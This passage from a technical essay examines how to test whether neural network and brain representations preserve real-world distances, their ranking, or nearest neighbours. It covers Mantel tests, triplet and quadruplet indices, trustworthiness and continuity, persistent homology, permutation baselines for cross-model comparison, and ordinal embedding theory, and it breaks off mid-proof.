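A rank correlation across many pairs can look much more significant than it is. The standard test assumes the distances are independent, but distances that share an item are not. With four towns, moving town A changes three of the six distances. The 783 million distances among Gurnee and Tegmark's world places come from only 39,585 places, and one badly placed city affects 39,584 of those distances.

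The Mantel test deals with this by shuffling items instead of distances. It has three steps:

1. Compute the correlation between the two distance tables.
2. Randomly reassign the item names in one table, moving each item's row and column together, and compute the correlation again. Repeat this many times.
3. Find the share of all the arrangements, including the original, whose correlation is at least as high as the original one.

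Each shuffled table still contains the distances of a real layout, so the permutation baseline has the same dependence among distances as the data. There are only 24 ways to assign the four towns' names to four points, so the Mantel test can't give a p-value below 1/24, or about 0.042. If the six distances were independent, a perfect ranking would have a probability of 1 in 720.

Raju (2026) applies the test to black-capped chickadees, which hide food in thousands of places, and zebra finches, which don't store food, in *Geometric Phase Transition Enables Extreme Hippocampal Memory Capacity*. Raju divided an arena into small areas and compared the physical distances between them with the cosine distances between the firing patterns of hippocampal neurons. The average Spearman correlation was 0.42 for the chickadees and 0.23 for the finches, with 1,000 permutations per session.

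The Mantel test was significant in all 39 chickadee sessions and all 8 finch sessions, even though Raju describes the finch code as a disorganised mist. Significance therefore establishes very little about the quality of a map. It rules out a complete absence of association, but with 300 areas and 44,850 pairs in a single session, even a weak association can be significant. In Raju's diagrams of the best sessions, the neural distances on the vertical axis run from 0 to only 0.003 for the finch, compared with 0 to 0.6 for the chickadee. Raju calls the finch's trend flat, but how steep it looks depends on the scale of the plot, and its rank correlation is 0.385.

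A small p-value also doesn't show that geography produced the match. Place names in one country tend to share a language and a spelling style, so a network that grouped names by spelling alone could easily pass a Mantel test. Shuffling places only within their own country tests finer geography better, because every shuffled table then keeps the differences between countries.

### Triplets and quadruplets

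Correlation coefficients are hard to picture, and two recent indices replace them with simple proportions. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, define them as follows:

- **Triplet similarity index:** the share of triplets of distinct items i, j, k for which both tables agree on whether i is closer to j or to k.
- **Quadruplet similarity index:** the share of quadruplets of distinct items i, j, k, l for which both tables agree on whether i and j are closer together than k and l.

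The triplet and quadruplet indices together cover every comparison between two distances, so ordinal preservation requires both to be 1 when there are no ties. The road layout at 0, 2, 5 and 9 gets one comparison wrong, A–C against C–D. Those two distances share town C, so the error lowers the triplet index, to 11/12. The layout gets all three comparisons between pairs with no town in common right, so its quadruplet index is 1.

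The reverse can happen too. Soares and colleagues place four points on a line at 0, 1, D and D + 2, where D is very large, and then move the last point to D + 1. From each point, the other three are still in the same order of distance, so the triplet index is 1. But the two close pairs, which were 1 and 2 apart, are now both 1 apart, so the quadruplet index falls to 1/3. A language model could produce a similar pattern if it spread out the towns of a country that appeared often in its training data and squeezed together those of a country that didn't. Each town's neighbours would be in the correct order of distance, but comparisons of distances in one country with distances in the other would fail.

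If the two layouts are unrelated and ties are negligible, both indices have an expected value of one half, regardless of the number of items or dimensions. This is an advantage over some popular similarity scores. In tests on independent random layouts, Soares and colleagues found that one of them, centred kernel alignment, ranged over nearly its whole scale as the number of items and dimensions changed.

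Ties lower the baseline, which is the score expected by chance. If p and q are the shares of tied comparisons in the two tables, the baseline is pq + ½(1 − p)(1 − q). On a circle of 12 months, each month has two others at every distance from one to five months, so 5 of its 55 comparisons are ties. Activation distances almost never tie, so chance gives a triplet index of 0.45 and even an excellent circle can't score above 0.91. Board games have the same problem, because many pairs of squares on a grid are the same distance apart.

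The indices are closely related to Kendall's τ. For n items with no ties,

(τ + 1)/2 = 4/(n + 1) × triplet index + (n − 3)/(n + 1) × quadruplet index

Triplets make up 80% of the comparisons among four towns, but only about 0.01% among 39,585 places. A Kendall correlation across a large table therefore depends almost entirely on quadruplets, and it can be high or low largely regardless of whether the distances from each place are ranked correctly. Researchers who care about those local rankings should report the triplet index separately.

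Sampling reduces the computation needed for both indices. About 18,400 random triplets are enough to estimate the index of a given table to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however many items the table contains. The error for a wider population also depends on how many items were sampled. The bound that Soares and colleagues prove for new items is about ±0.01 for 39,585 independently sampled places, but about ±0.34 for 48. These are worst-case bounds, but a study of a few dozen places can't make up for its small sample by using more triplets.

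A few badly placed items also have only a limited effect on the triplet index. If 2% of 1,000 items have wildly wrong activation vectors, the index falls by at most 6 percentage points, whereas a single such item can greatly increase the distortion. The effect of a dominant dimension of the kind Timkey and van Schijndel found isn't limited in this way, because it affects the distances among all the items.

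A score needs to be compared with 0.5, the level expected by chance. Soares and colleagues compared image and text vectors from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and give 0.57 as an example score. This means the two spaces agree on 57% of comparisons, which corresponds to a Kendall correlation of only 0.14 if there are no ties.

### Why text may give order without scale

There is a theoretical reason to expect language models to do better on order than on scale. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* develops it for word-embedding models, such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector and learn only from how often words appear near each other. The theory starts from a table of normalised co-occurrence:

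M(i, j) = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

P_ij is the probability that words i and j appear close together, and P_i and P_j are their overall frequencies. M is zero if the words are independent and positive if they appear together more often than by chance. Dividing by the frequencies stops common names from looking close to everything.

The central assumption is translation symmetry, which means M depends only on the distance between two words' positions in time or space. A single function C, called the kernel, then gives the whole table: M(i, j) = C(d(i, j)). The researchers checked this on 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, with windows of up to 16 words on either side. For months and years, the kernel was close to exponential decay.

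If the embedding has enough dimensions and M has no negative eigenvalues, training produces vectors whose inner products equal the entries of M, so w_i · w_j = C(d(i, j)). The distance between two vectors follows directly:

a(i, j)² = w_i · w_i + w_j · w_j − 2 w_i · w_j

= C(0) + C(0) − 2C(d)

= 2(C(0) − C(d))

If C falls as distance grows, the activation distance must rise, which preserves the ranking of distances. But once C is close to zero, it can fall little further. The activation distance then levels off just below √(2C(0)) and is nearly the same for places that are far apart and places that are extremely far apart.

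For the four towns, suppose that C(d) = exp(−d/2).

| Pair | Road distance | C(d) | Activation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| B–C | 2 | 0.37 | 1.12 |
| A–C | 3 | 0.22 | 1.25 |
| C–D | 4 | 0.14 | 1.32 |
| B–D | 6 | 0.05 | 1.38 |
| A–D | 7 | 0.03 | 1.39 |

The distances are all in the correct order, but the longest is only 1.57 times the shortest, instead of 7 times. The Pearson correlation is 0.90, lower than the 0.96 for the layout that did not preserve the order. If a network used these distances to plan routes, there would be almost no difference between 6 kilometres and 7.

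Short distances aren't to scale either. When d is small, exp(−d/σ) is roughly 1 − d/σ, so the activation distance is roughly √(2d/σ), the same square-root relationship as in the right-angled layout. This conflicts with the smoothness condition in Modell and colleagues' theory, which makes small activation distances proportional to small target distances. The two theories predict different curves near the origin of a Shepard diagram, so a careful plot of close pairs could help decide between them.

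On-manifold distances can match real distances much better than straight-line distances do. If towns lie 1 kilometre apart all along a road, translation symmetry makes every step between neighbours the same length, 0.89, so the steps add up to 0.89 times the road distance. The same vectors would therefore preserve road distances to scale along the curve, but only their ranking in a straight line. This may partly explain why Wurgaft and colleagues found much higher correlations along their curves, although their comparison was with the models' outputs.

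An experiment on months suggests that a network could learn the distance between two small towns even if they never appear together in any text, as may be true of most pairs. The researchers replaced the co-occurrences between months with the values expected by chance and built embeddings with 1,000 dimensions from the altered table. The months still formed a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" appear more often around some months than others, and these shared associations were enough to recover the calendar. Number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not help. A network could likewise learn the relative positions of two towns from the rivers, regions and larger cities that texts mention alongside each.

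### What would break the order

The prediction of perfect order depends on the assumptions. Any feature unrelated to location adds a squared difference to a(i, j)². For the four towns, adding 0.04 to the squared distance between B and D is enough to make B–D longer than A–D. Reversing the order of A–B and B–C, the two shortest distances, takes an extra 0.48. Small imperfections should therefore change the order of distant pairs well before they change the order of close ones.

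In Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, the largest principal component for US states mostly separated names with two tokens, such as West Virginia and North Dakota, from the rest. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* leaves this component out when it compares the model with geography. That is reasonable for showing that a geographic pattern exists, but a test of ordinal preservation on the full activation vectors has to include it. The same model splits years into separate digits, which makes 1735, 1835 and 1935 unusually similar, so years a century apart can be closer together in the model's representation than years a few decades apart.

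Ambiguous words cause a different kind of error. "May" is also a verb, so its word embedding is out of place among the months, which can distort its distances to the others. Language models can correct this from context. When the prompt was "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded as the vector passed through the layers. The years of the two world wars break translation symmetry more directly because so many articles discuss them, and they leave visible kinks in the curve of years. Place names probably have similar exceptions. London and New York may well appear together more often than other cities that far apart, and if C no longer depends on distance alone, the ranking of distances is not guaranteed to be preserved.

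The mathematical assumptions are also only approximately true. In the Wikipedia data, M has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so the trained vectors reproduce a modified table in which every negative eigenvalue is made positive. The ranking of distances is preserved if the entries of this modified table also depend only on distance and fall as distance grows. The researchers found that this is roughly true for months and years. The exponential curve also gives the wrong value at distance zero, but this doesn't affect the ranking if the error is the same for every word, because it changes all the squared distances by the same amount.

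Using too few dimensions can distort the ranking of distances more. If the kernel's length σ is half the length of a road, the largest component of the embedding follows a sine wave that turns back 77% of the way from the middle to each end. An embedding with only that component would fold both ends of the road inwards. But the researchers found that low-dimensional word embeddings of US states reflected geography more faithfully than high-dimensional ones, probably because they discarded noise and unrelated features. The best number of dimensions for preserving order therefore has to be found by testing.

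GPT-2's representations of years are the hardest case for the theory. Translation symmetry would make every one-year step equally long, but Modell and colleagues found that steps near the end of the twentieth century were several times longer than those near the beginning. The two studies used different models and texts, and Modell and colleagues first isolated one part of the activations, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But they show that a kernel fitted to Wikipedia can't replace a direct check of the distance ranking in a particular network.

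## Preserving neighbourhoods

Neighbourhood preservation requires only that each item keep its k nearest neighbours, so comparisons between distant pairs no longer count. This makes the standard easier to meet, because small imperfections tend to change the order of distant pairs first. Researchers often call a layout that meets this standard "topologically faithful", but "topological" has a different meaning in mathematics, and a layout can be faithful in either sense without being faithful in the other.

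### Continuous maps and nearest neighbours

Two shapes have the same topology if there is a homeomorphism between them. A straight road has the same topology as a winding copy of it, but not as a ring, because turning the road into a ring means gluing its ends together.

This definition is about continuous shapes, and for a finite sample it requires only a one-to-one pairing. A map is continuous at a town if all points close enough to that town land close to its image. In a sample of four towns, no town has others arbitrarily close to it, so every one-to-one pairing of the towns with four activation vectors is a homeomorphism, even a random one. Modell and colleagues assume that a homeomorphism connects years to activation vectors. Their assumption also covers all the moments between the sampled years, so no finite list of years can show whether it is true without further assumptions.

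Nearest neighbours can be checked in a finite sample, but they depend on distances. Suppose the four towns lie at 0, 1, 3 and 7 kilometres along the road, and a network places them at 0, 3, 4 and 5.5 on a line. This stretches the first kilometre and compresses the rest. The towns are still in order and the road is still in one piece, so the mapping is a homeomorphism of the whole road. But B's nearest neighbour changes from A to C.

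A network can also preserve neighbourhoods while breaking the road in two. If the towns form two dense groups with an empty stretch of road between them, the network could cut the road in the gap and move the halves apart, and every town would keep its nearest neighbours.

### False neighbours and lost neighbours

Venna and Kaski (2001), in *Neighborhood Preservation in Nonlinear Projection Methods*, studied methods that flatten high-dimensional data into a picture. The two scores associated with their work measure different errors. Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours, which are close in the picture but not in the original data. Continuity penalises lost neighbours, which are close in the data but not in the picture. To test a network for a map, a researcher uses the world as the reference in place of the original data, and the activation vectors in place of the picture:

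trustworthiness = 1 − 2/(nk(2n − 3k − 1)) × Σᵢ Σ_{j in U(i)} (r(i, j) − k)

continuity = 1 − 2/(nk(2n − 3k − 1)) × Σᵢ Σ_{j in V(i)} (r̂(i, j) − k)

U(i) is the set of items that are among i's k nearest neighbours in the network but not in the world, and V(i) is the set of items that are among them in the world but not in the network. The rank r(i, j) is 1 if j is the closest item to i in the world, 2 if it is the second closest, and so on, and r̂(i, j) is the same rank in the network. A false neighbour that is the hundredth closest item in the world therefore lowers the score much more than one that is just outside the k nearest. The fraction in front scales the penalty so that the largest possible one gives a score of 0, as long as k is less than half of n.

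For the layout at 0, 3, 4 and 5.5 with k = 1, the fraction is 1/8. Only B's neighbour has changed. Its false neighbour, C, is second closest on the road, so the penalty is 2 − 1 = 1 and trustworthiness is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. Its lost neighbour, A, is third closest in the network, so the penalty is 3 − 1 = 2 and continuity is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

These numbers look better than they are, because random neighbourhoods also score about 0.5 on both measures, as Kaski, Nikkilä and colleagues (2003) estimated in *Trustworthiness and metrics in visualizing similarity of gene expression*. For four towns and k = 1, the expected score by chance is exactly 0.5. A continuity of 0.75 is therefore only halfway from chance to perfect, even though the layout's only distortion is a stretched road.

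A layout that does break the topology can score higher. Suppose the twelve months form an evenly spaced ring in the world, and a network cuts the ring between December and January and straightens it. With k = 2, ten months keep both neighbours. December and January are now at opposite ends of the line, which lowers continuity to 0.91. Trustworthiness is still 0.98 or 0.99, depending on how the researcher breaks ties, because the false neighbours are only two months away on the ring. The scores are high partly because two damaged neighbourhoods out of twelve weigh less than one out of four. A researcher cannot tell from either score whether a layout has been cut or only stretched.

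*Local multidimensional scaling* likens the trade-off between the two errors to the one between precision and recall in information retrieval. It argues that trustworthiness often matters more, because people looking at a picture notice what is close together. That reason doesn't apply to activation vectors, which can be analysed without a picture, so a study of a network should report both scores.

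### Choosing k

A simpler score is neighbour overlap, the average share of an item's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both spaces. If the layouts are unrelated, its expected value is k/(n − 1). For the stretched road, it behaves as follows:

| k | Neighbour overlap | Expected by chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

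When k reaches n − 1, every item is a neighbour of every other, so any layout gets a perfect score. When k is very small, tiny changes in distance can replace an item's only neighbour. A single value of k can also test a geographic map at very different resolutions in different places, because ten nearest neighbours might cover a few streets in a dense city and hundreds of kilometres in a desert. On a chessboard, a square away from the edge has four equally close neighbours and then four diagonal ones, so 4 and 8 are sensible values of k, while 1 is arbitrary.

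The usual remedy is to report several values. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Self-motion as a structural prior*, did this for a network that moved through simulated Minecraft environments and learned to predict the next image. They wanted to know whether places close together in the environment were also close in the network's hidden state. They added a training signal from a second network that tracked position from velocity alone, and then compared the map with and without it. They used two summaries:

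- **The harmonic mean of trustworthiness and continuity.** It is low if either score is low. For the stretched road it is 0.81.
- **The local continuity meta-criterion.** This is neighbour overlap minus the k/(n − 1) expected by chance, as in the last column of the table.

In an indoor environment with changing light, the training signal raised the harmonic mean by 9.4% and the meta-criterion by 32.3%, averaged over neighbourhood sizes. The two percentages aren't comparable, because chance level is about 0.5 on one scale and 0 on the other. But at k = 5, the meta-criterion sometimes fell slightly. Yu and colleagues suggest that the original network had small clusters of places that merely looked alike, and that the training signal broke them up. Reporting only k = 5 could therefore have led to the opposite conclusion.

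Another option is to compute the overlap at every k and report the area under the resulting curve, as *Efficient visualization of chemical space* does. This avoids an arbitrary choice of k, but it mixes near neighbours with distant ones, which the neighbourhood standard is meant to keep separate.

### Loops and holes

Persistent homology is a way of looking for topological features in a finite sample. It connects points that are closer together than some threshold, raises the threshold gradually, and records when each feature appears and disappears. Features that last over a wide range of thresholds probably belong to the underlying shape, while those that vanish quickly may be noise.

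Suppose a network places the twelve months evenly around a circle of radius 1. In the most common version of the method, the researcher links every pair of points within the threshold and fills in a triangle once all three of its sides are linked. (Higher-dimensional pieces fill in the same way.)

| Threshold | Change |
|---|---|
| 0 | Twelve separate points |
| 0.52 | Adjacent months link up. The twelve pieces become one, and a loop appears |
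| 1.00 | Months two apart link up. Thin triangles fill in around the rim, but the middle stays open |
| 1.73 | Months four apart link up. Triangles such as January, May and September cover the middle, and the loop disappears |

The loop lasts from 0.52 to 1.73, which is strong evidence of a ring. If the network had laid the months along a straight line, they would have joined into one piece without forming a loop. Persistent homology therefore detects a cut between December and January that barely changes trustworthiness or continuity.

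But it has two weaknesses. It uses distances, so a horseshoe whose ends almost touch can look like a ring. It also ignores which month each point represents. If the network arranged the months around the circle in a random order, the loop would appear and disappear at the same thresholds. A long-lasting loop shows that the activations form a ring, but a neighbour test is still needed to show that the months follow calendar order around it.

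A representation can have the right labels but the wrong shape. Lin and Kriegeskorte mention a study of grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves, which found that the cells' joint activity forms a torus. A torus is the surface of a doughnut, and it has two independent loops and an enclosed hollow, while a flat room has none of these. The torus arises because the code repeats, so a set of grid cells with the same spacing has nearly the same activity at places a full period apart. The finding reveals a great deal about how the cells encode position, but it also means that their activity alone isn't a faithful copy of the room.

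### Topological representational similarity analysis

The methods so far either keep every distance or reduce each pair to neighbours and non-neighbours. Lin and Kriegeskorte developed a version of representational similarity analysis that covers the range in between. It transforms each distance d using a lower threshold l and an upper threshold u:

- 0 if d is at most l
- (d − l)/(u − l) if d is between l and u
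- 1 if d is at least u

With l = 1 and u = 4, the six road distances 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7 become 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1, 1 and 1. In the transformed table, A and B appear to be in the same place, and 4 kilometres looks the same as 7. If l and u are almost equal, the table is nearly a list of which places are near each other. If l is 0 and u is the largest distance, it is the original table on a new scale.

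Compressing both ends of the distance scale is reasonable because noise can swamp differences between very small distances, and moving two stimuli farther apart gains little once they are easy to tell apart. Two things can also be far apart in many ways in a high-dimensional space, so large distances may vary from one brain or network to another for no important reason.

The method can also use shortest routes through linked points, as Isomap does. Lin and Kriegeskorte use 40 points sampled from a figure of eight to show why this helps. The table of ordinary distances is nearly the same whether the strands cross in the middle or only come close. But a crossing creates a short cut that changes the shortest routes between many pairs, so the two tables of routes look very different.

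They then tested whether discarding distance information helps to identify brain regions. Using scans of 24 people viewing 62 images, they tried to recognise each of eight visual regions in one person from the average tables of the others. The best thresholds were 40% and 65% of the distance ranking, but tables that emphasised topology did not differ significantly from tables that emphasised geometry (p = 0.43). Tables that kept only the very closest neighbours did significantly worse than either. A similar test on ten copies of an image classifier, trained from different random starting points, gave broadly the same result, except that the fuller distance tables did better with enough added noise.

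These results partly support the neighbourhood standard. Much of the distance table is redundant for telling layers and regions apart, but medium-range comparisons matter, and a test limited to the closest neighbours discards them. The experiment also provides little evidence about exact distances, because Lin and Kriegeskorte replaced distances with ranks before applying the thresholds. Two layouts with the same distance ranking would therefore have given identical tables.

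### Permutation baselines for comparing networks

Much of the recent evidence about neighbourhoods comes from comparing networks with one another. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Several similarity scores rose with capability. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) asked how much of that rise was an artefact of network size.

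They used 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their accompanying texts. A vision model processed the images and a language model processed the texts, giving two layouts of the same items. They did this for 204 pairs of models and, following the original study, took the highest score over all combinations of layers.

Size can inflate such scores in two ways. One is through width, the number of entries in an activation vector, because unrelated vectors in a very wide network are all about equally far apart. Centred kernel alignment, which compares tables of inner products, is especially vulnerable. Gröger and colleagues proved that for random vectors with a fixed amount of shared signal, the score approaches 1 as the width grows, however weak the signal. Neighbour overlap avoids this problem. If two layouts of n items are unrelated, each item's two neighbour lists are random sets of k items, which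 share k²/(n − 1) members on average. The expected overlap, as a fraction of each list, is therefore k/(n − 1) at any width. With 1,024 items and k = 10, that is just under 0.01.

The other is depth. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 combinations of layers to choose from, and two with 40 layers each have 1,600. The highest of 1,600 chance scores is usually higher than the highest of 144.

The permutation baseline corrects for both. Like the Mantel test, it compares the original score with scores from shuffled items, but every score is the highest over all combinations of layers. Each shuffle pairs the texts and images differently, using the same new pairing for every layer. If s is the original score and t is the threshold that only 5% of the scores exceed, counting s, the corrected score is (s − t)/(1 − t), or 0 if s is below t.

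Repeating the search over layers after every shuffle is essential, because correcting each combination separately and then choosing the best would still favour deep models. The table shows how strongly each score tracked the language models' capability before and after the correction.

| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Centred kernel alignment, linear | 0.86 | 0.45 |
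| Procrustes distance (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The whole-layout scores lost much of their trend, and with it most of the evidence that this kind of agreement grows as models improve. Neighbour overlap kept nearly all of its trend. All 204 pairs still scored above chance on the whole-layout measures, which suggests that the models share more than neighbourhoods.

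Gröger and colleagues also checked whether neighbours were similar distances apart in different models. They used a version of centred kernel alignment that gives each pair of items the value exp(−distance²/2σ²), so a small σ limits the comparison to very close pairs. At σ = 0.1 the raw scores were near 1, but for most pairs of models they were indistinguishable from chance. They concluded that the models share which items are neighbours but not the local distances between them.

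That test may have had little power. A very narrow kernel gives almost every pair of different items a value near 0, which would explain why the raw scores were close to 1 whatever the models had learned. It would also leave little room for real agreement about distances to show. Agreement did appear at σ = 0.5, so the conclusion depends on how narrowly "local" is defined.

### Spanning trees and matched distances

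The comparison has another problem, which You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, set out to fix. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores the sizes of distances, whereas centred kernel alignment covers the whole layout and uses numerical values. A difference between them could come from either contrast. You and colleagues therefore compared all four combinations:

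| | Which items are linked | Links and their distances |
|---|---|---|
| **Local** | Neighbour overlap | Neighbour overlap, weighted by distance agreement |
| **Whole layout** | Spanning-tree overlap | Spanning-tree overlap, weighted by distance agreement |

The minimum spanning tree is the set of n − 1 links that joins all n items with the least total length. Joseph Kruskal, who later developed the stress score, published a simple way to build it in 1956. His method goes through the pairs from closest to farthest and keeps a link only if it joins two pieces that are still separate. The links it keeps are exactly those at which separate pieces merge in persistent homology. Spanning-tree overlap is the share of links that two layouts' trees have in common.

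On the road, the tree links A to B, B to C and C to D. In the layout at 0, 3, 4 and 5.5, it has the same three links, so the overlap is 1, even though B's nearest neighbour changed. Stretching a line never changes the tree if the towns stay in order, so the tree is a better test of a road's topology than nearest neighbours are. Stretching a two-dimensional map, however, can change its tree.

The tree also has to link groups that neighbour lists can leave unconnected. With items at 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10 and k = 2, each item's two nearest neighbours are in its own group of three, but the tree must include the link from 2 to 8. If a network reversed the order of the second group, the neighbour lists would stay the same, but the tree would link 2 to 10 instead.

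You et al. used the same 1,024 items, 204 pairs of models and permutation baseline. Every pair scored above chance on neighbour overlap and tree overlap, and both scores generally rose with model size. They concluded that agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods to global structure.

Calling this result "global" overstates it. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour (if there are no ties), and these make up more than half of its links. Only a few links cross large gaps, and a network could get most of those wrong without much effect on the score. Neighbour overlap and tree overlap had a rank correlation of 0.97 across the 204 pairs, as expected if they measure mostly the same thing. A separate score for the links between groups would be a stronger test of global structure.

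To bring in distances, You and colleagues kept the shared links and gave each one a weight. They first divided all the distances in each layout by its 90th percentile, so that the two had a comparable scale. Their weight then amounts to

weight = (smaller distance ÷ larger distance)^(1/τ)

where τ sets the tolerance. The score falls as τ shrinks, and the table gives the share of the unweighted, corrected score that remained.

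| τ | Weight if the distances differ by 1% | Neighbour overlap remaining | Tree overlap remaining | Pairs above chance, neighbours | Pairs above chance, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 85.6% | 83.0% | 204 | 204 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 39.2% | 34.9% | 204 | 204 |
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 204 | 201 |
| 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 204 | 174 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 183 | 82 |

At τ = 0.01, about 6% of the agreement remains at either scale. When You and colleagues replaced distances with cosine similarities, or with distances adjusted for the local shape of the activations, between 3 and 6% remained at this tolerance. A test on videos and their descriptions showed the same pattern.

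The fall to 6% does not imply large mismatches, because a mismatch of 1% removes almost two-thirds of a link's weight. Two copies of the same network trained from different starting points might well fail this test too. The row for τ = 1 is easier to interpret, because the weight there is the ratio of the two distances. The remaining share of about 85% suggests that the distances on shared links typically differ by about 15%, which is a moderate disagreement.

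Shuffling the texts destroys most of the shared links along with their distances, so a pair of models can score above chance just by having more links in common. The counts of pairs above chance therefore don't show that the models agree about distances. To isolate the distances, a researcher could keep the shared links fixed and shuffle only the distances among them. This control would matter especially in high-dimensional spaces, where the distances to near neighbours may all be similar and a 15% mismatch could easily arise by chance.

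The trend with model size is better evidence. Within families of language models, the average rank correlation between size and neighbour overlap was 0.91 without distance weights, 0.74 at τ = 1 and 0.29 at τ = 0.0001. Shrinking all the scores by the same factor would leave a rank correlation unchanged, so the decline isn't simply a result of the stricter weights. Some of the decline may still be noise, because at the strictest settings the score depends on the few links whose distances happen to coincide. Together with the results of Gröger and colleagues, the trend is reasonable evidence that larger models increasingly agree on which items are close. The evidence that they increasingly agree on how close those items are is much weaker.

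### Why agreement between networks is not agreement with the world

None of these comparisons includes a target distance. If two networks both placed the towns at 0, 3, 4 and 5.5, their neighbour overlap with each other would be 1, but each would have an overlap of only 0.75 with the road. Networks can agree because they share a distortion, particularly if they learned from similar data. A vision model and a language model might both put a castle in Wales close to one in Japan, because castles look alike and articles about them use the same words.

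The inference works better in the other direction. Let s₁ and s₂ be two networks' neighbour overlaps with the world, and s₁₂ their overlap with each other. For each item, the neighbours that each network gets right all come from the same list of k, so the two sets of correct neighbours must share some members if both are large. It follows that

s₁₂ ≥ s₁ + s₂ − 1.

If both networks keep 90% of the true neighbours, they must share at least 80%. If they share only 20%, they can't both keep more than 60%. Similarly, if two networks both preserve the same target distances up to a scale factor, their own distances must match up to a scale factor. Disagreement between two networks can therefore rule out the claim that both are accurate, but two networks can agree and still both be inaccurate.

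A researcher can test a map directly by replacing one of the two networks with a table of distances in kilometres and keeping the rest of the procedure, including the shuffles and the search over layers. The size of the overlap then matters more than its statistical significance. For Gurnee and Tegmark's 39,585 world places and k = 10, chance gives an overlap of about 0.00025. An overlap of 0.01 would be 40 times the chance level, but 99 out of every 100 neighbours would still be wrong.

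## How the three levels relate and how much of a layout each one fixes

A layout that preserves distances exactly also preserves their ranking, and a layout that preserves the ranking keeps every item's k nearest neighbours for every k. With only a few items, neither converse holds. As the items become more densely packed, the differences between the levels shrink, and under certain conditions the ranking alone determines the layout up to a similarity transformation.

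### Implications and counterexamples

The first implication holds because multiplying by a positive constant preserves order. If a(i, j) = c · d(i, j) for every pair and c is positive, then d(i, j) > d(k, l) implies a(i, j) > a(k, l).

For the second, the other items can be listed from closest to farthest from any chosen item. Under ordinal preservation, the network's list has the same order, so its first k entries are the same. If distances tie, as on a chessboard, this holds for any k at which the next item is strictly farther away.

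The four towns A, B, C and D, at 0, 1, 3 and 7 kilometres, show that the converses fail. If a network places them at 0, 1, 3 and 5.5 on a line, every town keeps its nearest neighbour, but the ranking changes. A–C is shorter than C–D on the road (3 against 4) and longer in the network (3 against 2.5), although the Spearman correlation is still 0.94. If the network instead places them at 0, 1, 2.9 and 7.5, the distances are 1, 1.9, 2.9, 4.6, 6.5 and 7.5, in the same order as on the road. But C–D is 15% too long and B–C is 5% too short, so no single scale factor can convert the network distances to road distances.

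We can see how much each level fixes by holding A at 0 and D at 7 and letting B and C move along the line between them, with B before C.

| Level | Where B and C can go | Share of all placements |
|---|---|---|
| Metric preservation | B at 1 and C at 3 | A single point |
| Ordinal preservation | C anywhere before 3.5, B anywhere in the first half of A–C | 1/8 |
| Neighbourhood preservation, k = 1 | Anywhere that makes each gap longer than the one before | 1/6 |

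With so few towns, the full ranking of distances fixes little more of the layout than the nearest neighbours do. C could be 100 metres or 3.4 kilometres from A.

### Neighbours at every k

Checking neighbours at more values of k makes the neighbourhood standard stricter. In the layout at 0, 1, 3 and 5.5, C's two nearest neighbours are B and D instead of A and B, so a test at k = 2 detects the reversal that a test at k = 1 misses.

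Soares and colleagues proved that, if there are no ties, two layouts of n items have the same neighbours at every k from 1 to n − 2 exactly when their triplet index is 1. A triplet index of 1 implies the same neighbours by the argument above, which used only comparisons between distances that share an item. Conversely, the same neighbours at every k imply the same order from every item, because the third-nearest item, for example, is the one that is among the three nearest but not the two nearest.

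Preserving neighbours at every k does not guarantee ordinal preservation, because a layout with a perfect triplet index can still get quadruplets wrong. In a continuous region, however, a map that keeps all triplets throughout a ball also keeps all quadruplets in the concentric ball a quarter as wide. Arias-Castro (2015) uses this earlier result in *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding*.

Some comparisons fix much less of a layout than triplets do. *Lens Depth Function and k-Relative Neighborhood Graph* (Kleindessner and von Luxburg, 2016) studies comparisons that identify the most central of three objects. On a road, the most central of three towns is always the middle one, so a complete set of answers gives the order of the towns but nothing about their spacing, however many towns there are.

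### Why a dense ranking fixes the layout

Triplets constrain the spacing more tightly as items are added. Shepard argued in 1966 that when points fill a whole space, the ranking of their distances fixes their layout up to a similarity transformation. Arias-Castro, Berenfeld and Kane (2023) retrace his argument in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Multidimensional Scaling, Including Internal Unfolding and External Unfolding*. A map that keeps the ranking must send spheres to spheres, so it must be either a similarity transformation or an inversion, which turns a sphere inside out. Inversions change the order of distances, so only similarity transformations remain. Arias-Castro and colleagues point out that Shepard assumed, without saying so, that the map covers the whole space.

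A finite sample is harder to handle, and Kleindessner and von Luxburg (2014), in *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding*, gave the first formal proof that a large one is enough. They started from the full ranking of distances. Arias-Castro extended the result to triplets and simplified the proof. It rests on these assumptions:

- The items come from a bounded, connected, open region of d-dimensional flat space, and they fill it ever more densely.
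- The second layout also lies in d-dimensional flat space, within some bounded area.
- The second layout gets every triplet right.

The second layout then approaches a similarity transformation of the first. After showing that the limiting map is continuous, Arias-Castro's proof runs as follows in the plane:

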